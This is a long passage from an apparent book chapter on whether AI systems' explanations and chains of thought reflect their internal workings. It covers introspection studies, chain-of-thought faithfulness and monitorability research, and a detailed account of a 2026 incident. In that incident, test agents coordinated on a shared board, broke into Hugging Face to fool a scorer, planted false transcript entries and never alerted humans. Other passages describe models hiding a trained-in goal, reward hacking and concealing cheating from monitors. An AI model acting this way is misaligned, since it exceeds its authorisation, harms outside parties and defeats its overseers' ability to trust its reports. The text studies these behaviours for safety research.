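A model may have some access to its own states even if it gives a false report about one sum. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for such access in October 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The conversation contained no clue, so rereading it would not help the model answer.

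Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injection when there had been none. This is far from reliable self-report, but the successes are hard to attribute to imitation of human explanations.

In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to use it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended if he had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended partly on its recorded internal state. The experiment also shows how such a report can mislead, because the researcher had planted the intention the model accepted.

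Training may improve these reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give natural light relative to quiet surroundings. The models never saw these preferences written down, yet they could describe them with some accuracy when asked. Further training on correct descriptions made the models' reports more accurate, including reports about decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make.

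A lender would need this kind of report for a credit decision, but it covers how much each factor counted and leaves out the steps by which the network weighed them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also from 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain more of their internal workings. The training covered three kinds of question: what a feature represents, how changing an internal activation would affect the output, and which words in the input mattered. Existing interpretability methods supplied the reference answers.

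After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds. A model also generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even a more capable one, which suggests some privileged access to its own workings. However, such a model can also learn any mistakes in the answers it is trained on. If researchers had trained Haiku on their first, mistaken label for the "6 plus 9" feature, it could have learned to repeat that label. Dourish and Button wanted to build the connection between account and mechanism into the software, whereas this training only makes a match more likely.

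Training can also make a model's reports worse. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so it did not reveal its motive when asked. One supposed bias favoured answers that encouraged people to vote, and another favoured answers to legal questions that included advice to call the emergency number. When asked about top law schools, the model listed five and then added advice to call the emergency number.

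Inside the model, a feature for the biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 prompts when they were not laid out as a conversation. When the model continued the law-school answer, 42 per cent of samples mentioned the emergency number and 56 per cent mentioned voting. When the researchers suppressed the features for the biases, these figures fell to 6 per cent and zero. The internal evidence revealed a cause that the model had learned not to state. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss one that nobody had planted.

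### What interpretability and accountable behaviour have in common

Explaining a sum to someone and tracing it inside a network are different activities, though each can help with the other.

| | Accountable behaviour | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What an action is and why it makes sense in its setting | Which internal computations produced an output |
| Audience | The people involved, with whatever they already know | Mainly researchers, developers and auditors |
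| Timing | During the action, or when someone asks | Usually afterwards, though monitors can run during the action |
| Test of success | Others can respond, object or put a misunderstanding right | Changing the computation changes the output as predicted |

The carrying explanation passes the test in the first column, since a child who didn't understand it could ask where the 1 came from and get a useful answer. The attribution graph does better on the second test but wouldn't help the child. A machine could also act accountably without a readable mechanism, and researchers could fully understand the mechanism of a machine whose behaviour baffled everyone around it.

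Mittelstadt and colleagues help explain why the two are easy to confuse. They observed, before attribution graphs existed, that most explainable AI produces simplified approximations of a complex system. They compared these with scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Such a model is useful to someone who knows where it stops working, but can mislead a layperson who is given it as an explanation. The comparison also fits attribution graphs, which approximate a network's behaviour on one prompt and may not hold for the next.

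Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Tim Miller's review of research, describe everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and discuss the answer. Someone might ask Haiku why it answered 95 and not 92. An explanation based on the carrying method would have no reason to mention 92. One based on the graph could say that the model estimated the sum at about 92 and the last-digit route then settled on 95. That explanation is short, faithful as far as anyone knows, and easy to follow.

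Mittelstadt and colleagues call approximate models a "do it yourself kit" for making explanations like this, but a person still has to do the making. To reach a simple story about two routes, the Anthropic researchers had to discard most of the graph, group features by hand and leave out those that only indicated that the prompt was about numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs not particularly useful on their own and had to build an interactive display to explore them, with which a trained person could usually get the overall picture in one to two hours. So even a specialist's view of a mechanism is an account made for particular readers.

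As in the credit example, the explainer can also choose which of several true explanations people hear. Even with a faithful graph, a company could report one route through the network and leave out another.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that his interpretability team at Anthropic had shifted its main effort from fully reverse-engineering models to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations and investigations into why models misbehaved. He also listed "legible public communication" about the causes of misbehaviour as a growing need.

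Readable neurons may help with monitoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. This method did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A monitor like this could work while a model is still writing its answer, as an ordinary account can. But its alert would go to the people overseeing the model, so the user would still have only the model's own words.

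## Reasoning models: whether written reasoning explains the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, whereas Haiku explained its sum only afterwards. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Their developers trained them to do this because it improves the answers. In Sacks's commenting machine, one part did the work and another described it. A chain of thought might do both, in which case readers would see the reasons for the answer as the model arrived at them.

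### Working memory and running account

A model multiplying 347 by 28 might write that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, then add the two to get 9,716. The text serves as working memory if the network reads the partial results back and uses them. It is also a running account that a person can follow and check for mistakes.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model sometimes has to write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which calculate each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. The calculation for a later token can use the results of lower layers for earlier tokens. But a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass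 through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do.

The argument shows that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but the rest may not. A model ranking ten loan applicants might need to write out the arithmetic, but it might also give weight to their addresses without saying so.

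The usual training does not correct this. The model attempts a problem many times, writing a chain of thought and an answer each time, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the sequences that ended in a correct answer more likely. A flawed chain of thought gets the same reward as a sound one if both end in the right answer.

Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in not grading the chain of thought. Developers penalise a chatbot for answers that look harmful, so it learns to produce answers that look harmless. They don't have to apply that pressure to the chain of thought, so it may contain plans that the answer would leave out. But this removes only one cause of misleading text. Training still doesn't reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, compare the chain of thought to the network's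 internal activations. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-scoring answer, and whether it also contains what an observer needs depends on how much that information overlaps with what helps the answer score well.

### The hint test

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chains of thought mention something that demonstrably affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* describes a test with three steps:

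1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model further, rewarding only correct answers. At first the model mentioned hints more often in its chain of thought, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

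Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment had much the same design, but they questioned people afterwards, whereas the hint test examines what the model wrote while it was working.

The test has two main limits. First, a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so a low score shows how often it omits an influence it didn't need to write about, but not that the rest of the text is false. Second, a model that always mentions the professor may still omit influences that nobody has tested.

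The models in that experiment are now old, and newer results are mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what developers had published up to October 2026. Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that chains of thought from GPT-6 Astra were less faithful in some scenarios than those from an earlier model. The companies use different tests, so neither result can directly replace the 25 per cent figure. Davies and Bearman also cite a study of 18 leading models in which Mayne and colleagues made "a positive case for faithfulness" because the models' explanations helped to predict their behaviour.

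Hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the text rationalises an answer the model has already reached. Davies and Bearman describe two more. First, a model may need to produce text because the extra tokens allow more computation, even if the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can look for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Second, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. If so, paraphrasing the text should make the model's performance worse.

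### Solving one maze with the working for another

Extra text can help a model even when the text is unrelated to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mazes, where a program can check every line of the model's written reasoning.

Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells containing walls, a start and a goal. The researchers solved the mazes with A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest score:

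score = moves made so far + estimated moves still needed

The estimate counts the rows and columns between a cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A cell reached in 7 moves that lies 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal scores 14, which is the 7 moves plus the estimate of 7. Whenever the algorithm added a cell to its list or finished with one, it recorded the cell's position, the number of moves taken to reach it and the estimate. This log served as the chain of thought.

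The researchers then trained small language models from scratch, using a Qwen model's design cut down to about 380 million parameters. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct paths. Some models were given only the path, and others were given the correct log before it. A third group was given the log from a different, randomly chosen maze, followed by the correct path for the current maze. The training mazes were either corridors without loops or grids with randomly placed walls. The table gives the percentage of new mazes the models solved.

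| Training mazes | Working shown in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridors | Correct log | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | Log from another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct log | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Log from another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on the wrong logs wrote logs that never fitted the maze, but they solved more mazes than models trained on correct logs. When the researchers mixed correct and wrong logs in training, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the wrong logs became the majority. They concluded that the consistency of the logs mattered more than their meaning.

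Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the models further training that rewarded only correct paths. The model that had learned from random-wall mazes and correct logs went from solving 56.2 per cent of such mazes to solving 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. After the same training, the corridor model's logs were still valid in about 98 per cent of its correct solutions on familiar mazes.

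Log length was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem, so a long log did not indicate careful thought. On mazes unlike those in its training, the length of the corridor model's logs had almost no relation to how much searching A\* had to do.

These results show that an improvement in a model's answers after it writes out its working doesn't prove that it uses that working. They do not show that written reasoning is always meaningless. A model that can solve a maze after writing an irrelevant log evidently doesn't need a relevant one, so the experiment did not test tasks that a model cannot do without meaningful working. Korbak and colleagues also expect readable text because models have learned English, which these small models never had. Valmeekam and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, and got largely consistent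 results.

### Whether to read the tokens as reasons

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, thinks people should stop reading chains of thought as reasoning. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) prefer the neutral name "intermediate tokens". Their leading example is DeepSeek's report on R1, which drew attention to an "aha moment" in the model's text. When a person says "aha", their understanding has usually just changed. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the only change for the model is one more token in its text. R1's text runs to pages even for small problems, so readers tend to pick out familiar phrases and assume that the rest makes sense, much as Garfinkel's students made sense of random advice.

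The paper summarises two of the group's studies of people who read these texts. In the first, training on R1's long, meandering text improved another model's accuracy most, but people rated that text lowest for interpretability and found it hard to follow. In the second, seeing the chain of thought or a summary of it made participants more likely to accept answers they could not check themselves, whether those answers were right or wrong.

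Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but consider this accidental and expect it to become rarer as developers train more heavily on answers alone. They recommend checking the solution itself, ideally with a program designed for that kind of problem. They also object to making the text more readable for its own sake. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and according to the paper, retraining it to write readable English made its answers worse, with no measured improvement in the validity of its reasoning.

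Korbak and colleagues had made the opposite case a year earlier. They agree that chains of thought are incomplete, but want to use them to detect misconduct. Plausible working gives a user little help in deciding whether an answer is right, but an overseer may learn a lot from one sentence, even if the text leaves out most of what the network computed. For example, models that cheat on a task sometimes write "Let's hack" before doing so, and a monitor, usually another language model that reads the text, can raise an alarm.

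Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning could provide such evidence. The model may have a *propensity* to write its reasoning down, which can reveal misconduct but could disappear. Or writing it down may be a *necessity* because the task is too hard to complete otherwise. They expect many of the worst things an AI system could do to require long planning, and if so, some of the plan would have to appear in the text. The maze experiment does not count against this, since those models did not need to write out the relevant working.

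*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), however, reports experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which monitoring failed in some cases at each of three levels of necessity. The loan example suggests how this can happen, since the model can need the text for its arithmetic but not for whatever a monitor is meant to detect. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the same gap and present the text as an additional safeguard that cannot prove a model safe.

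The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should rely on the text and for what, and less about what the text is. Text that reveals an intention to cheat justifies an investigation, but innocent-looking text is a much weaker reason to trust the model. Checking the solution, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, works well for a maze, where a program can confirm that the path reaches the goal. It is harder for a ranking of loan applicants, because a biased ranking can look reasonable.

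### Monitorability asks for less than faithfulness

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Researchers usually define it more narrowly for chains of thought. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines it as how reliably a monitor can infer a particular property, such as deception, from the text, which depends on the monitor as well as the model.

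A chain of thought is faithful if it includes what produced the answer, and monitorable if someone can use it to detect what they are looking for. For example, if a lending model's chain of thought includes an applicant's address, a monitor may correctly flag the model for using addresses, even though the text omits everything else that affected the decision. A chain of thought can also be faithful but not monitorable if it is written in a shorthand that nobody can read.

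*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to shorten their reasoning to reduce computation. After this training, their chains of thought were mostly less faithful, as measured by how well they predicted the models' answers to related questions. But they mostly still revealed when something inserted into the question had influenced the answer. Where they became worse at revealing this, the decline depended on how much the reasoning had been shortened, not on its final length.

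One way to score monitorability is to train two copies of a model, one with a flaw and one without, and see whether a monitor can tell them apart:

score = share of the flawed model's outputs that it flags × share of the sound model's outputs that it clears

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the first and clears 90 per cent of the second scores 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores zero, and tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

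Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used this score and a more elaborate version that gives credit for flagging an output only if the output shows the bad behaviour. They created the flawed models by rewarding the wrong thing in three tasks. In the first, the instructions set a word limit, but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. The models learned to break the limit every time, sometimes writing three times the allowed length, while their chains of thought were mainly about how to stay within it. In the second, a model had to rate pairs of responses that people liked equally, and training rewarded it for preferring those written by Google's Gemini. In the third, training rewarded code that passed some of its tests but not all.

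Across the three tasks and three models, 87 per cent of the flawed models' outputs showed the wrongly rewarded behaviour, compared with 5 per cent of the sound models' outputs. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of these outputs on average. Its average score of 0.17 was worse than random guessing, because it cleared almost everything. Nobody had trained these models to mislead a monitor or graded their reasoning. In their reasoning, they wrote about the task they had been instructed to do, but they did what training had rewarded.

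A cheaper method is to grade the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate two qualities: *legibility*, meaning whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage*, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Anwar and colleagues rate each from 0 to 4 and combine them:

score = √(legibility × coverage)

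A perfectly clear text that leaves out most of the reasoning might get 4 and 1, for a combined score of 2. The method is quick, but it measures whether the text would be a sufficient explanation, not whether the model used the reasoning in it. If Haiku had written out the carrying method before answering 95, the text could have received full marks on both scores even though the network used its two other routes.

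### Why the text is revealing less

Progress in AI may make chains of thought less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, increased what models could do without a chain of thought, as did some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards answers, could increase models' control over their chains of thought, as could training on text written by other models.

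OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by this number, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The typical probability is a geometric average. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, lower perplexity matters if it comes with more ability to work without writing, because fewer tasks then force the model to put its reasoning in the text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship and calls on all leading companies to publish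 their figures.

Both of OpenAI's measures are imperfect. A model that doesn't need its chain of thought may still write an honest one, and a model that can control its text might not use this ability to conceal anything. But OpenAI concluded that the results together indicate models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Developers could avoid some bad training practices, but they are unlikely to give up better pretraining, because it is one of the main ways they improve their models.

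Published results on current models fit this prediction. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought and said the model could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though its text remained legible and informative. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

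Davies and Bearman want developers to publish enough evidence for outsiders to follow the decline. They set out five conditions that monitoring depends on, each with something to disclose:

1. *The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.* Qualified outsiders should have access to the original text and to relevant details of the network's design.
2. *People can read it.* Developers should report a legibility score.
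3. *It is faithful.* They should report a set of tests that covers all three kinds of unfaithfulness.
4. *The monitor catches harmful behaviour.* They should report how much it misses.
5. *The text adds something to watching the model's actions.* They should compare monitors that can read the text with monitors that cannot.

The first condition supports the others, since outsiders need the original text to check the remaining scores. Users of commercial models usually see only a summary of the reasoning. In the review, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed everything on the list, but each item appeared in at least one company's reports. Publication alone may not stop the decline in monitorability, since OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less monitorable, drew criticism for it and still released the model.

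### Training for readable reasoning

If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks clear and harmless, the model may learn to change its text without changing its behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google DeepMind's account of a small experiment in which training put direct pressure on the chain of thought. During training, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the text. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model continued to mention cheating about as often as before.

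The harm probably depends on how much pressure the training applies. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, and its investigation found that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern about the accident.

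Korbak and colleagues point out that pressure can also be indirect. If companies showed users the model's original reasoning, embarrassing passages might lead them to train the model to write more presentable ones. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation for or against showing the reasoning, although doing so might seem the obvious way to make a machine accountable.

Prover-verifier games reward text for being easy to check and include an opponent that tries to exploit the checker. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*:

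1. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a written solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays a "helpful" role in which it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. It also plays a "sneaky" role in which it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

As the game went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training the prover only to be correct had made its solutions harder for people to check. The game reduced this problem, but the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did from training for correctness alone.

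The sneaky solutions show what can happen when training rewards a model only for convincing its reader. The game limits this by training the verifier on misleading solutions and by using problems whose correct answers the researchers already know, but many real decisions have no known correct answer. The game also improves the model's justification of an answer without making it a report of how the network found that answer. A helpful prover could explain every sum by carrying digits, even if its network added the numbers another way. Such an explanation is enough for someone checking homework, and this use fits Kambhampati and colleagues' advice to verify solutions.

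Yan and Hewitt tried to bring the chain of thought closer to what training rewards. They had a language model examine outputs that had earned different rewards and guess what was being rewarded, then added this guess to the instructions during training. Models trained this way began to write about what was really being rewarded, including "We need to produce buggy solution" in the coding task. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the score used. The method doesn't require knowing the flaw in the reward in advance, but the guess must be good enough.

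Anwar and colleagues reward the chain of thought for carrying information about the output, without using a monitor or asking whether the text looks good. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an output. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the reward is:

reward = log(probability of the output after its own chain of thought ÷ average probability of that output after each of the chains)

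Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, each followed by an output. The first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, reading its own chain would not help predict it, and the reward would be log(1), or zero. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given text, so that it cannot easily increase its reward by giving words private meanings.

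The method repaired much of the damage done by other training. Anwar and colleagues first trained an open OpenAI model to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method then recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the saving in length. They also applied it to a coding model that earlier training had taught to conceal faulty solutions. A monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the faulty solutions before the new training and 37.4 per cent afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding longer text instead raised detection to only 3.9 per cent.

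The researchers acknowledge that no training reward can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. A model could also earn the reward without explaining its decision. A lending model, for example, could end each chain of thought with "so I will refuse", which would make the refusal easy to predict without giving the reason for it. In the researchers' tests, the improvements came with greater faithfulness, so the models were probably doing more than stating their answers. But an applicant would still need a specific test to find out whether her address had counted against her.

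## The Hugging Face incident: reconstructing why AI agents acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The agents' chains of thought became the main evidence about the incident. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

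### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the intended flaw could not lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

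Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared OpenAI system. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had got it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them.

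The agents therefore looked for ways to fool this imagined scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### The records and how the investigators read them

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained an agent's chain of thought, the commands it issued and the results. Many were millions of tokens long. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

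At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the fifteen messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack.

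OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts using a simpler rule: include any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the board. With these, the investigators took a new random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and six more only to the agent that produced them. They estimate that the final set covers just over 90 per cent of the board's activity. From the fuller set, the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

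Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read it, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. In twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated the passages it found. Other agents summarised the results in well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

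The investigators list this as a serious limitation. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' conduct look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

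At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false entries that agents had planted while testing ways to fool the scorer. One agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The examples found were all small and obvious, though subtler ones would have been harder to detect. The investigators found no sign that agents had altered their chains of thought to fool the scorer. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and the investigators do not know why they assumed this. In this respect the reasoning was more reliable than the record of actions, although a chain of thought can still omit what influenced a model.

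### Which motives they found

The investigators asked analysis agents to examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts, in private data | 89 |
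| Obtaining shared systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or taking a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 per cent because of solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the ranking fits the circumstances, because many agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution and could calculate the flag without one. They thought they still needed a way to make the flag look honestly obtained.

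The low figure for helping others covers only reasons for joining the attack. Elsewhere on the board, agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against it, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". The investigators believe it ran the experiment but could not confirm this.

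Agents often wrote that the attack was off limits. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

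OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim passages of reasoning, so they paraphrased the others and marked the parts they were unsure of. Much of the evidence available to readers therefore consists of paraphrases of passages that an AI model selected.

### What they could not determine

The investigators could not question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They could not, for example, tell new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. The motives in the table are therefore based on what the agents wrote and how well it matched their actions, not on experiments testing whether the stated reasons affected their behaviour.

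It is also unclear how far the agents were following orders. Once on the board, they received requests and assignments that they may have treated as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in some settings. The agreed scope did not cover this question, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

The investigators do not know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also could not find out why some agents thought that Hugging Face might be hosting part of the test, and they could not understand a few phrases in the messages.

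### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI's technical report answers largely different questions.

| Question | Outside investigation | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents break in? | In outline | Step by step |
| How did they organise themselves? | In detail | In outline |
| What reasons did they give? | In detail, with quotations and paraphrases | In brief |
| How did training contribute? | Outside its scope | Examples and trends from training |
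| What warnings did staff miss? | Outside its scope | A list of alerts and decisions |
| What will OpenAI change? | Outside its scope | A plan of action |

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training that had sometimes rewarded it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents had also learned to share information through improvised channels, and the more serious cases became much more common during one training run.

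This explains how the agents became disposed to cheat, whereas the outside investigation explains what they hoped to gain on 11 July. Both answer the question of why they did it. OpenAI could also run experiments that the outside investigators could not. In preliminary tests, models were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym when given the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. That is good evidence that the test conditions mattered, but it does not identify the agents' reasons.

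The two accounts disagree about the main motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online", while the outside investigators think most were after the scorer. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier attempts. But a developer who accepted OpenAI's version might only hide the answers better, which would not stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to disguise how it got it.

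The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while the outsiders found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

Two honest accounts of one event can differ because their writers have different evidence and different readers. OpenAI had the training records and was explaining a security failure to customers and the industry. Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts and wanted to understand the agents. Both also had a stake in what they published. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, and the investigators acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.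 OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### Intelligible to one another, less so to people

Much of what the agents did on the board was accountable, in Garfinkel's sense, to the other agents. They labelled messages as questions, answers or offers, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources. In one case, a file that only its owner was supposed to replace had disappeared, and the owner was not responding. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later thanked that agent for taking over. The countdown let the others see the replacement as an emergency measure rather than a breach of the rule.

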